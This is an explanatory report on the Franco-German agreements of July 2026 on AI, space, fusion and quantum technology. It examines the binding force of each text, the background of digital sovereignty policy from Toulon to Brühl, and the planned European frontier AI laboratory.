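# The Franco-German technology agreements of July 2026 on AI, space, fusion and quantum technology

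## What was agreed on 17 July 2026, and in which documents

The Franco-German technology agreements of July 2026 are a group of political texts in which France and Germany agreed to work more closely on artificial intelligence (AI), space, nuclear fusion and quantum technology. They came out of two meetings in the Rhineland on Friday 17 July 2026. In the morning, the two countries' leaders met with their foreign and defence ministers at Nörvenich air base as the Franco-German Defence and Security Council. A few hours later, the wider cabinets met at Augustusburg Palace in Brühl for the 26th Franco-German Ministerial Council.

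The French and German governments produced seven separate texts and also referred to four informal papers on space. Only some of these texts are signed, and most appear to create no legal duties. No treaty or "pact" on technology was agreed on 17 July 2026. The news agency dpa headlined its report *Germany and France strengthen technology alliance* (2026), which fairly describes the intention, but no document bears that name.

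The common aim is technological sovereignty, meaning the ability to build, run and control important technology without depending on suppliers one cannot influence. The Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) used the term for quantum technology in its conclusions but did not define it. The two governments did record a common understanding of the narrower idea of digital sovereignty, which is that Europe should become more able to act independently while keeping its markets open and continuing to cooperate with "trusted international partners". They want to depend much less on non-European technology suppliers while still partnering with the leading AI nations, but they did not say what happens when these aims conflict.

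### The two councils

President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz had begun the evening before with a working session at Bensberg Palace near Cologne. On Friday they flew by helicopter to Nörvenich, where the defence council met in a hangar, according to the German federal government's *Galerie de photos* (Bundesregierung, 2026). The German defence ministry's press release *Deutsch-Französischer Verteidigungs- und Sicherheitsrat stärkt strategische Zusammenarbeit von Deutschland und Frankreich* (BMVg, 2026) lists the participants as Macron, Merz, the defence ministers Catherine Vautrin and Boris Pistorius, and the foreign ministers Jean-Noël Barrot and Johann Wadephul. They dealt mostly with nuclear deterrence, armaments and Ukraine. The technology they covered was mainly military space systems and a possible shared data platform.

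Augustusburg Palace (2026) announced that other German ministers would meet their French counterparts in Brühl from early morning, before military honours at 11 am and the full council. The ministers for finance, the interior, labour and research were among those present, according to Reuters captions in the Miami Herald (2026).

The present legal basis for both councils is the Treaty of Aachen, which Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel signed on 22 January 2019 to supplement the Élysée Treaty of 1963. Article 23 requires the two governments to meet at least once a year, alternating between the two countries (Federal Foreign Office English translation, *Treaty between the Federal Republic of Germany and the French Republic*). The joint cabinet meeting, which the treaty calls the Council of Ministers, adopts a multi-year agenda of projects. Commissioners for Franco-German Cooperation monitor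 that agenda and report to the ministers.

Article 4 covers the defence council, the "political steering body" for the two countries' mutual defence commitments. The council is to meet regularly at the highest level. Koenig, Kreilinger and Dittrich (2019) pointed out in *Aachen Treaty* that it had existed since 1988, although the treaty says the two states "shall establish" it.

Article 21 of the treaty also contains a binding obligation on technology. France and Germany "shall intensify" their cooperation in research and digital transformation, including AI and disruptive innovation, and shall set up a coordination process and common funding mechanisms for joint programmes. The obligation is very general, though, and specifies no amount, institution or date. In 2019, Koenig and colleagues welcomed the mention of AI but were already worried about the follow-up. One of the treaty's first priority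 projects was a "virtual centre" linking existing AI research facilities in both countries, and they found it unclear how the centre would work or whether it would have enough money. The texts of July 2026 are best read as a new attempt to give Article 21 specific content.

The two councils published separate conclusions, and a promise in one set may be missing from the other. The two texts also use "backbone" for different things. The "data backbone" in the Ministerial Council's text is IRIS², the EU's planned network of communication satellites, while the "sovereign digital backbone" in the defence text is a possible military platform for data, AI and cloud computing.

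### The documents and their signatories

The German research ministry (BMFTR) named the signatories of four texts in a press release, which the technology industry association Silicon Saxony republished as *Research collaboration between Germany and France is a show of solidarity* (2026). Research minister Dorothee Bär signed all four for Germany.

| Document | Type | Signatories | What is public |
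|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions of the 26th Ministerial Council | Conclusions | None; a joint text of both governments | Full text |
| Conclusions of the Defence and Security Council | Conclusions | None; a joint text of both governments | Full text |
| Joint Research Action Plan | Work plan of two ministries | Dorothee Bär; Philippe Baptiste, French research minister | Summary |
| Joint Declaration of Intent on Fusion Research | Joint declaration of intent | Bär; Baptiste | Summary |
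| Common positions on the EU Quantum Act | Position paper | Bär; Baptiste; Anne Le Hénanff, French minister for AI and digitalisation | Summary |
| Roadmap on breakthrough innovations | Roadmap | Bär; Roland Lescure, French economy minister | Summary |
| Statement on AI safety and development | Joint statement | Both countries; the summary gives no names | Summary; full statement attached to a news service's notice |
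| Four papers on IRIS² and radio frequencies | Non-papers | None named | Titles and some main points, in the Ministerial Council's conclusions |

The conclusions are available in English and German. The German versions are the Franco-German Ministerial Council's *Schlussfolgerungen des 26. Deutsch-Französischen Ministerrats* (2026) and the Franco-German Defence and Security Council's *Schlussfolgerungen des Deutsch-Französischen Verteidigungs- und Sicherheitsrats* (2026). Both are labelled "courtesy translation", so the English wording is safer to rely on.

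Only summaries of the four texts that Bär signed appear to have been published. The Ministerial Council's conclusions describe three of them in a sentence or two each. The conclusions do not name the fourth, the Joint Research Action Plan, although it is the broadest of the research texts.

The AI safety statement is separate from the short paragraph on AI safety in the conclusions. The regulatory news service MLex summarised the statement in *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026). It reported that the two countries will strengthen their cooperation on AI safety and development, already have some projects under way, and want the partnership to complement existing EU and UN frameworks.

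Even official summaries deserve some caution. *Working together to build a secure Europe* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the German government's English account of the day, spells out IRIS² as an infrared imaging system, although it is a communications network.

### What each kind of text binds a government to do

A text is binding in international law if the states intended it to be, which drafters signal through their wording. The Treaty of Aachen uses "shall" throughout, has a clause on entry into force, and is equally authentic in German and French. The two sets of conclusions have none of these features and are unsigned. They are political commitments by the two governments as a whole. The pressure to keep them comes from the next annual meeting, where the same governments review progress in public and have to explain what became of their promises. Neither set attaches a sum of money to any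 of the technology projects.

A joint declaration of intent comes from individual ministries, so it ranks lower in the hierarchy of government. A good example is the *Joint Declaration of Intent on Bilateral and European Cooperation in Research* (2026), which the French, German and Polish research ministries signed on 11 March, four months before the Brühl texts. The ministries call themselves "Participants" and write that they "intend" to deepen their dialogue. On extending bilateral programmes to all three countries, they promise only to examine the matter, within the available financial resources. Any of them may leave at any time and "should" give six months' notice. Under the last clause, the declaration creates no legally binding rights or obligations.

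The fusion declaration probably contains the same clause, although the published summaries do not confirm this. It is likely because the same two ministries used the same type of document a few months earlier, and because the BMFTR release on Silicon Saxony's site says the two countries reaffirmed "their intention to cooperate more closely". Ministers signed the fusion declaration, whereas senior officials signed the March one. This makes the fusion declaration more embarrassing to abandon, but does not turn a statement of intent into a treaty.

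In the quantum position paper, France and Germany commit to arguing for the same points in Brussels on the EU Quantum Act, a planned European law to support the development and industrial use of quantum technology. The two countries cannot pass the law by themselves, and nothing known about the paper would stop either of them from accepting a compromise later.

A non-paper is weaker still. Governments circulate non-papers informally, usually unsigned, to steer a negotiation by testing positions they can later drop. The Ministerial Council cited the four space papers by title in its conclusions, which gave them some extra weight because the points it repeated there are now the declared policy of both cabinets. The Council gave no dates for the papers, which may well predate the meeting.

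The roadmap on breakthrough innovations is a plan of joint steps between SPRIND, the German Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, and a French agency that did not yet exist when the ministers signed. SPRIND's *Is a French Agency for Breakthrough Innovations Coming Soon?* (2026) reports that a Franco-German task force urged France in June to create an agency that could work directly with SPRIND. Without one, Germany would have no partner to carry out the roadmap with.

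The joint statement on AI safety announces a policy. It gives the two AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced AI systems, political backing to work together, but does not by itself give them staff or money.

### The Joint Research Action Plan and the HIPOBAT battery project

The Action Plan comes closest to a programme of work. According to the BMFTR release, the two research ministries use it to review their work under the Franco-German Research Roadmap since the 2025 Ministerial Council in Toulon and to set priorities for new measures on AI, fusion and batteries. Quantum technology and breakthrough innovation also play an important part, and the ministries stress their cooperation in the EU's research programmes. The release contains no budget, list of projects or deadlines. According to the release, the fields of cooperation match those in the High-Tech Agenda, Germany's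 national technology strategy, so on the German side the plan follows existing government priorities.

More is known about the earlier work on AI. *Future Cooperation in AI Research, Development, and Infrastructures* (2025), an annex by BMFTR and MESR (the French research ministry), dates from September 2025 and seems to belong to the roadmap that the Action Plan reviews. The two ministries called technological sovereignty in AI vitally important, alongside the development of AI that serves society.

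In the conclusions, the Ministerial Council singled out the battery project HIPOBAT (High Power Batteries) as a success, alongside joint AI research by the German institute DFKI and its French counterpart INRIA. HIPOBAT's researchers are working on the trade-off between energy density, which determines how long a battery lasts before it needs recharging, and power density, which determines how fast it can take in and release energy. The University of Münster's *Innovative Development of High-Performance Batteries* gives the example of an electric car with a range of only 300 kilometres that recharges in under ten minutes.

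The teams study how ions and electrons move during charging and discharging, how the cells heat up and how they age. They use today's lithium-ion and sodium-ion cells with liquid electrolytes as the reference and aim for solid-state batteries of both kinds. Sodium, a component of table salt, matters for sovereignty because a battery without lithium, cobalt, nickel or graphite would need far fewer imported raw materials. Olivier Guillon of Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large German research centre, and Martin Winter of Münster and Jülich lead the German side. Mathieu Morcrette of the Université de Picardie Jules Verne and Jean-Marie Tarascon of the Collège de France lead the French side.

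HIPOBAT, which is praised in the agreements, began on 1 May 2024 and runs until 30 April 2027, according to the project database becosearch, whose entry *HIPOBAT* lists six German sub-projects, in Jülich, Münster, Braunschweig, Aachen, Gießen and Ulm. The German research ministry is paying €3,809,100 for Jülich's share and, according to becosearch's *HIPOBAT* entry for Ulm, €1,354,778 for Ulm's, or about €5.2 million for these two shares alone. At Brühl the governments committed to deepening both this cooperation and the AI research, and to bringing in other EU countries. HIPOBAT's current German grants then had a little over nine months left. Continuing the work beyond April 2027 will require a new funding decision, which the conclusions do not contain.

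### Signed, set up, will deepen, will examine

With texts this soft, the verb is usually the quickest guide to how far a promise has got.

The Franco-German Ministerial Council recorded that the two countries had agreed on the fusion declaration, "signed today". "Signed" refers to a completed act whose date and signatories can be identified, but it doesn't show how much they promised in the document.

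France and Germany "have convened" a high-level working group on outer space. The German version uses *eingerichtet*, "set up", which means that the group already exists. The conclusions give neither its members nor a reporting date.

The promise that the governments "will deepen their cooperation" on data centres, by promoting good conditions for investment and exchanging experience with planning permits, is much looser. It has no starting level, target or end date, so almost any later contact between the two ministries would count as keeping it.

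The Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) wrote that the two states "will examine" the sovereign digital backbone, which commits them only to studying it. They could then decide against building the platform and still have kept the commitment they made that morning.

Phrases such as "we recognise" and "we welcome" require no action from anyone. A weakly worded statement can still be checked if it includes a date. The governments wrote only that a third EU country was "expected" to join their initiative on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, but they expected this before the end of the summer, so anyone could check by October whether it had happened.

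## From Toulon to Brühl: August 2025 to July 2026

Most of what the two governments agreed at Brühl goes back to their previous joint cabinet meeting, in the French port of Toulon on 29 August 2025. At Brühl, the Franco-German Ministerial Council welcomed "significant progress" on the economic programme from Toulon and promised to add new projects to it. The subject had become more urgent in June 2026, when the US government cut foreigners off from two of the most advanced AI models for eighteen days and France and Germany gave up on building a fighter aircraft together.

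### The Toulon agenda

Eight working groups prepared the programme, known as the Franco-German Economic Agenda. The German Federal Government's *Deutsch-französische Wirtschaftsagenda* (2025) lists 27 flagship projects, five of them on cutting-edge technology and four on digital sovereignty. Some are hardly projects, such as number 7, which consists of recognising that a special electricity price for industry is important.

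The technology projects were more definite. The two states wanted a leading role in a jointly subsidised European project on AI. They planned to bring their quantum-computing communities together to work on software and industrial uses, and to write a joint roadmap for space. France was to appoint senior experts to advise on breakthrough innovation. The governments mentioned fusion only in the energy chapter, where they referred to a planned bilateral arrangement. The research ministries added their annex on AI research in September.

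On digital sovereignty, the governments promised to expand the use of two office software suites in their administrations: La Suite numérique, from the French state's digital directorate DINUM, and openDesk, from the German public company ZenDiS. They backed strong protection for highly sensitive data in the cloud and agreed to discuss extraterritorial laws, foreign laws that can apply to data held in Europe. They also promised a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November.

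One result came before the summit, on 29 October, when the European Commission approved a consortium for "digital commons", which are openly shared digital tools and resources. The Sovereign Tech Agency's *Regain digital power* (2025) lists France, Germany, the Netherlands and Italy as the consortium's founders. The consortium has its own legal personality, so the four states can use it to develop and run shared infrastructure.

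Earlier in the week of the Toulon meeting, President Donald Trump had threatened countries that regulate and tax digital services with tariffs or limits on exports of US semiconductors and technology. Merz replied that the EU's digital rules expressed European sovereignty, according to Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*. Macron said that sanctions over those rules would amount to coercion and require a European response, but he conceded that Europe depends on others for cloud technology. That dependence made the export threat more serious than the tariff threat, because a ban on chip exports can stop a data centre from being built, while a tariff raises costs.

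The leaders also played down an old quarrel over nuclear power. *Standing together for growth and security* (dpa, 2025) reported that Germany would no longer oppose French nuclear energy through European regulation, and that France would support hydrogen pipelines and closer links between the electricity grids. Agence Europe found the written text more cautious than Macron's account. In the text, the governments promised to develop common perspectives, which "could" lead to joint proposals on treating low-carbon energy sources equally.

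### What the Berlin summit produced

Macron, Merz, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and ministers from 23 EU member states attended the summit in Berlin, according to the German Federal Government's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* (2025). In the Council of the European Union's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), France and Germany later reported to the other member states that more than 900 people had taken part, and called the meeting a starting point for action across the EU.

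Its largest figure was the more than €12 billion that companies pledged to invest in Europe's digital economy. AFP's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025) noted that Merz gave no further details, so it is hard to tell how much of the money was new. AFP also reported 18 new AI partnerships worth €1 billion. It cited a study by the German digital association Bitkom that put the capacity of Europe's data centres at 16 gigawatts in 2024, compared with 48 in the United States and 38 in China.

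The two governments entered a partnership with Mistral, a French AI developer, and SAP, a German business software company. A founding document was to set out its governance, scope and financing. Public administrations would then deploy selected applications between 2026 and 2030, according to BMDS, the German digital ministry.

Both governments wanted lighter rules for AI and tougher ones for cloud companies. They supported delaying the EU AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Euronews (2025), citing a draft, reported that the Commission would postpone these requirements from August 2026 to December 2027. In a joint paper, the two governments asked the Commission to apply the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, to cloud services. In the same paper, they complained of "predatory practices" by some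 cloud and AI companies, as heise online's *Sovereignty Summit* reported. The Commission announced three investigations into the cloud market the same day.

In *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage*, Blankertz (2025), an economist at the anti-monopoly group Rebalance Now, criticised the summit's "awkward silence" about the American threats. A few days earlier, the German government had celebrated a €5.5 billion investment by Google in German data centres, and much of that money would probably go on chips from Nvidia, another US company. Blankertz argued more broadly that changing suppliers does not remove the underlying dependencies. A European cloud company that runs on Nvidia chips, for example, is still exposed to the export limits Trump had threatened in August.

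Digital Watch's *Europe ramps up bid for digital independence* reported that France and Germany set up a joint task force to define a European digital service and decide how to measure sovereignty. This was probably the most useful result for the agreements of 2026, though the least conspicuous, because no government could write a rule favouring European services without settling those questions.

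### The disagreement over buying European

The French government has long wanted a "European preference", under which public buyers would favour European suppliers. Germany accepted a limited version at Toulon, where the two governments agreed to work towards "targeted" preference rules in strategically important areas of industrial production, including public procurement. Macron presented this as convergence.

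The difference was still evident in Berlin. French economy minister Roland Lescure called for European preference as a principle in procurement and regulation but ruled out a general exclusion of US providers, according to heise online's *European Digital Summit*. Macron went further, saying that buyers should choose a European solution wherever one exists. He argued that China and the United States already favour their own companies.

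Merz preferred to make the state an "anchor customer", a large and reliable buyer whose orders help young suppliers grow. He did not reject "Buy European" clauses but did not want to exclude any company that follows the rules, heise online reported. As an example of the state as customer, he promised the federal administration sovereign digital workplaces within three years, but left open whether it would stop using Microsoft Office.

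In practice, the two approaches differ in how much freedom the purchasing official keeps. An anchor customer may still buy the American product if it is better or cheaper, while a strict preference rule requires the official to justify that choice or forbids it. The German approach carries less risk of American retaliation, but it depends on ministries placing the orders.

The two countries had no common position on a digital tax. Merz's coalition was still discussing what a levy on platforms could look like, and Merz said possible US reactions would also have to be considered.

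Table.Media's *Digital summit* (2025) reported that Austria introduced a declaration for all EU member states at the summit. The *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* prioritises European-based solutions but also recognises the strategic role that large companies can play in value chains.

### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export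 Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order.

The US government lifted the restriction on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

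In August 2025 Trump had threatened penalties over Europe's regulation of US companies. The order led to European users losing access in June 2026 over a security concern that had nothing to do with European policy. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". French Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu cited the episode when he announced on 16 June that France's domestic intelligence service would leave Palantir, according to Großwald's *France's DGSI Drops Palantir for ChapsVision After a US AI-Access Restriction*.

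At the VivaTech technology fair in Paris the next day, German digital minister Karsten Wildberger said that "rules can change overnight" and that sovereignty means being able to act when they do. He also insisted that sovereignty is not isolation (Davies, 2026, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*).

The policy predated the order. The joint task force had been at work for months, and the Commission had published its own proposals nine days before the order. The order made the policy easier for ministers to explain, because the cut-off they described was no longer hypothetical.

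### The common definition presented at VivaTech

At the fair on 17 June, the two digital ministries published the definition of digital sovereignty they had lacked in Berlin. It appears in the Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty, which accompanies BMDS's *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026). The two cabinets endorsed the paper's "common understanding" at Brühl a month later.

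The governments define digital sovereignty as the "capability and capacity to develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technologies" independently and securely. The purpose is that the EU, a state, an administration or a private organisation keeps the final decision over its own activities. They divide this into six dimensions:

| Dimension | Examples of what to check |
|---|---|
| Ability to enforce rules | Headquarters of the provider's top holding company; ownership; foreign access to data |
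| Ability to design and use technology | Research base; finance for start-ups; expertise among buyers |
| Economic value creation | Share of value, research and skilled jobs in the EU |
| Protection of data | Safeguards for the most sensitive data, including against non-EU laws |
| Substitutability and interoperability | Open standards; modular design; cost and time needed to change provider |
| Infrastructure resilience | Data centres and computing power in the EU, under domestic control |

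A service does not have to do well on all six dimensions. Strength in one can make up for weakness in another, depending on the context, and the requirements rise with the risk. An American-owned service with open interfaces and European data centres might therefore be acceptable for a city's event calendar but not for its health records. The outcome depends on how much weight the buyer gives each dimension.

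The compromise over buying European is clearest in the first dimension. France got a criterion that the parent company's headquarters should be in an EU state, and Germany got an alternative that allows the headquarters, under certain conditions, to be in a "trusted international partner state". Both countries accepted that the criteria must respect the EU's trade agreements and that cost matters.

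They describe trusted partners by their conduct, above all respect for human rights, democracy, the rule of law and data protection. Most of the practical effect depends on whether the United States qualifies, because the largest cloud providers are American. France and Germany could both sign this wording and later disagree about whether it does.

The paper is not legally binding. It creates no duty to invest or spend and imposes no conditions on what private companies buy. The governments also excluded defence and national security, so the definition does not apply to the military data platform that their defence council took up in July.

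Stéfane Fermigier, co-chair of CNLL, a French open-source industry association, welcomed the recognition that sovereignty is everyone's concern and not only the state's. He added in *Sur le Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) that the governments had left other points out entirely. eco, the German internet industry association, called the criteria an important benchmark but warned against fragmented national approaches. It also wanted faster permits and competitive energy prices for data centres. Five days after publication, the Franco-German Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of both parliaments, adopted its own resolution on digital sovereignty. The Bundestag passed it on to German members in *Beschluss der Deutsch-Französischen Parlamentarischen Versammlung vom 22. Juni 2026* (2026).

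The ministers also relaunched the Franco-German Forum for the Future, which is based on Article 22 of the Treaty of Aachen. The governments had decided at Toulon to refocus it on digital policy. Companies, researchers and officials are to produce a catalogue of sovereign alternatives for public buyers and a method for measuring what digital dependence costs businesses, according to BMDS's *Franco-German Forum for the Future* (2026). The catalogue could matter more than the definition, since purchasing officials need product names. French digital minister Anne Le Hénanff could point to first applications from the partnership with SAP and Mistral.

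### The EU Tech Sovereignty Package

France and Germany wrote the joint paper mainly to influence the EU Tech Sovereignty Package, which the Commission presented on 3 June 2026. According to Belfer Center (2026), the package contains two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act for the semiconductor industry. It also contains two strategy documents, one on open-source software and one on digitalisation and AI in the energy sector.

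The Commission had struggled with the same disagreement as Paris and Berlin. *Europe's push to loosen Big Tech's grip runs into Europe's own divisions*, published by The Next Web and citing Reuters, reported that the EU was still arguing over what digital sovereignty should require on the eve of publication, and that the debate had visibly softened the package. The Belfer Center judged the result an important step forward but thought some provisions could have been more ambitious.

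The joint paper appeared two weeks after the package, too late to change the published proposals. It can now only influence the negotiations, for which the two governments said at Brühl that they were "joining forces". The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states sit, decide on an equal footing, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). In the Council, a law of this kind normally needs the votes of 15 of the 27 states, representing 65 per cent of the population. France and Germany together have about a third of the EU's population, which makes them hard to outvote, but they would normally still need the votes of 13 other states to pass a law.

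The two laws entered this procedure in the summer of 2026. *EU Tech Package Unveiled*, by the law firm Akin Gump, puts adoption in 2027 on current planning assumptions. Until then, the Franco-German definition remains a negotiating position, and public buyers can use its criteria only as far as existing procurement law allows.

### The FCAS fighter and the KNDS agreement

France and Germany had already tried to build a sovereign defence technology together on a very large scale. The Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a joint plan with Spain, centred on a crewed aircraft called the New Generation Fighter, with drones to fly alongside it and a "combat cloud" to carry data between them.

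In June 2026 Macron and Merz agreed to end the joint fighter programme. The governments had tried for months to settle a dispute between the French manufacturer Dassault Aviation and Airbus, partly over who would make key decisions. *German Chancellor Teases Defense Work With France After FCAS Split* (Wall, 2026) reported that the governments eventually decided it was better to part ways. Merz called the end of "a long-standing blockage" an opportunity for industry to develop combat aircraft in other ways.

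The decision concerned the FCAS fighter, and Wall does not say whether the partners will continue with the programme's drones or combat cloud. The head of the German air force, Lieutenant General Holger Neumann, expected Germany to look for a partner for a new fighter, which would still have to work with uncrewed aircraft and connect to other systems. The military therefore still needs a shared data network, even without the joint aircraft.

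Twelve days after Merz spoke about the split at the Berlin air show, the two governments did settle the question of control at another company, KNDS. It makes tanks and other land weapons and was formed in 2015 by the merger of France's Nexter Systems and Germany's Krauss-Maffei Wegmann. The two states announced in the German Federal Government's *Joint Press Release* (2026) of 22 June that they intend to become joint shareholders with equal stakes and equal governance rights. They also agreed on oversight of security matters and allowed for a possible stock market flotation.

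KNDS was easier to settle than the fighter programme because it was already a single company, so the governments had to divide rights between two owners rather than authority between two rival manufacturers. The agreement was still conditional when they announced it, because the German parliament had yet to approve the money. Both states will also review their shareholdings regularly, so parity may not be permanent.

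The fighter's failure raised the stakes for the July meetings. Euronews's same-day report, *Merz hosts Macron in Cologne for key defence talks* (2026), described the talks as coming one month after the collapse of FCAS. At the air show, Merz had promised that the defence ministers would bring a road map to the July council, with "a small number of genuinely relevant and executable projects" and stronger governance. At Nörvenich, the Franco-German Defence and Security Council agreed to intensify cooperation in six areas but promised only to examine the shared data platform. This postpones the question of who decides when the partners disagree, which had divided Dassault and Airbus.

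## Civilian AI: a research centre, frontier models, industry and data centres

France and Germany were already funding joint AI research before the Toulon meeting. In October 2019 they declared that they would build a common network for AI research and innovation, and they invited researchers to apply for joint funding in 2020 and 2022. The two calls led to 29 projects, worth about €25 million together, according to the annex on AI research that BMFTR and MESR wrote after Toulon. That is roughly €860,000 per project, enough to pay a small team for a few years but far less than it costs to train a large model.

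In the annex, the two research ministries mostly promised to link what already existed, and they committed no new money. They wanted more regular coordination between researchers, joint events (starting with a workshop in Saarbrücken in November 2025) and a website to present results. They also agreed to strengthen existing exchange and doctoral programmes and to set up a process for jointly choosing larger "strategic projects", which could include AI chips, cybersecurity and AI for scientific discovery.

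The boldest idea in the annex is to couple Europe's first two exascale supercomputers into a "virtual AI gigafactory", and the ministries promised to look for ways of doing so. The two machines, each built for at least a billion billion calculations per second, are JUPITER in Jülich and Alice Recoque at a computing centre of the CEA, the French atomic energy commission. Letting researchers in both countries send jobs to either machine would be fairly easy. Training a single model across both would be much harder, because the chips that train a model have to exchange results constantly and these would be hundreds of kilometres apart.

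### The French-German Center on AI

On 18 June 2026, at the VivaTech fair, DFKI and Inria signed an agreement to found a French-German Center on Artificial Intelligence. Research ministers Bär and Baptiste attended the signing. According to DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026), the centre will be a permanent structure with its own offices at the two institutes' existing sites.

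Its core is the "Project Factory", where researchers from both countries will turn joint projects into prototypes and software. Companies will get direct access to the projects and can use them to develop products for manufacturing, health and transport. Universities, other research clusters and public administrations can also take part. The institutes plan exchanges, summer schools and career paths that span both countries, and a think tank to advise politicians and businesses on regulation, ethics and standards.

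DFKI's chief executive, Antonio Krüger, said the institutes were "moving beyond mere declarations of intent". The new centre is more concrete than the "virtual centre" of 2019, since it has a founding agreement and an opening schedule. But DFKI's announcement includes no budget or staffing figure. At Brühl a month later, the governments praised the institutes' joint research in a passage that did not mention the centre.

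DFKI and Inria planned to set up the offices step by step from July and to launch the first programmes in late 2026. A DFKI spokesman expected operations to begin by the fourth quarter (Kaufmann, 2026, *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*). It is unclear whether they have begun, but the institutes could still be on time if they start by 31 December.

### The European Frontier AI initiative

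Training frontier models is very different from making prototypes in a project factory. To train the models, France and Germany are relying on a second project, which began at the European Commission.

The Commission announced the Frontier AI Initiative in its Apply AI Strategy. The OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026) describes it as mainly a way of coordinating others' work: the Commission convenes experts, aligns research spending and safety testing, and connects Europe's supercomputers with AI developers. By the Berlin summit in November 2025, where France and Germany promoted public-private work on frontier AI, the plan had become more specific, and the two governments and the Commission now wanted a laboratory. In *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported a launch date of late March 2026 and cited an internal document that listed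 30 top researchers as supporters.

The founders planned a non-profit organisation. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists its early research priorities:

- reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error and receives a reward for good results
- agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own
- physical AI, for robots and other machines
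- world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change

The March date slipped, and in July the Franco-German Ministerial Council was still working on the legal "entities" for the initiative. It promised progress "in the very short term".

Heads of state and government launched a laboratory project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), in Paris on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) lists seven founding states: Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. EFAI appears to be the Frontier AI initiative under a new name, since both are non-profit laboratories with public and private backers, and both have the support of France, Germany and the Commission.

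The two governments found five partners, when at Brühl they had expected one. It is unclear whether any of the five joined by the end of the summer, as planned. At the launch, four and a half months after Brühl, the Commission promised to speed up approval of a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), the same legal form as the digital commons consortium of 2025, so EFAI's own consortium did not exist yet. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of operations, more than a year after the launch date that Bertuzzi reported. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) mentions an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, the head of the Polish research institute IDEAS.

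EFAI also has funding, unlike most of the Franco-German technology promises. The founders say the first phase will provide more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the German IT company Schwarz Digits and the American chip designer AMD, have initially committed €800 million over five years. The participating states plan to add 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers, also for five years. A GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour, so this equals about 11,400 chips running day and night.

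These resources are large for a research institute but modest for an AI developer. The private commitment is €160 million a year. Mistral, itself small next to its American competitors, announced investments of around €1.7 billion in September 2025 alone, as Kaufmann noted. The laboratory is meant to support European sovereignty, but AMD, one of its founding partners, is subject to the American export rules that Trump threatened to use in August 2025.

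### Arguments for and against a public laboratory

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, made the fullest case for the laboratory before its launch. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* mainly argues that commercial laboratories have less reason to spend years on an unproven approach because they are under pressure to "release or perish". A non-profit, it argues, can take that risk, especially in research on making models more reliable, and hand over its successes once private investors are ready to pay for them. The EFAI founders similarly argue that some projects are too long-term for venture capital and need more computing power than universities can provide.

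CFG also argued that the cost of developing frontier models forces countries to pool their resources or stay out. It said this cost was growing by a factor of 3.5 a year and cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, from 2027, only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train a frontier model. No single European university and few European companies can pay that much.

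The same figures can also be used to argue against the laboratory. If costs really kept growing at that rate, developing a frontier model would cost about 150 times as much in the fifth year of EFAI's funding as in the first, but the private partners have committed a fixed sum. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* says more generally that European teams that copy today's leading laboratories on European budgets will lose on cost and speed, because they would need more capital than public funding in Europe can provide.

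Experts advising the European Commission were also cautious. Two days before the Brühl meeting, the Commission's AI Office published findings from more than 100 of them, summarised in the Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026). They stressed that private investment drives frontier AI around the world. They thought Europe should start by removing the obstacles that hold investors back, and that the most urgent of these over the next two years concern computing infrastructure and the energy to run it. Some also wanted governments to back selected high-risk projects. On this reading, a public laboratory would be useful alongside policies that improve conditions for companies, but would work less well in place of them.

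The experts also warned that the next one to two years could be decisive. Most of the first year will have passed by the time a laboratory opens in the second quarter of 2027.

The best answer to these objections is that EFAI should work on new types of model rather than try to catch up with today's. The Next Web points out that when the field moves to a new type of model, early entry and expertise matter more than capital. SPRIND is making this bet with its own €125 million competition, in which it says ten teams have been working since July. EFAI's founders seem to be making the same bet, as they describe the laboratory's work as going "beyond large language models", which fits world models and physical AI.

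I find this convincing as a reason to do the research, but less so as a route to sovereignty.

The founders want EFAI to practise open science, but a richer American or Chinese laboratory could apply a published breakthrough at scale first. CFG, by contrast, had imagined a place for security-sensitive research, with strong protection against espionage. The founders will have to decide which results the laboratory publishes.

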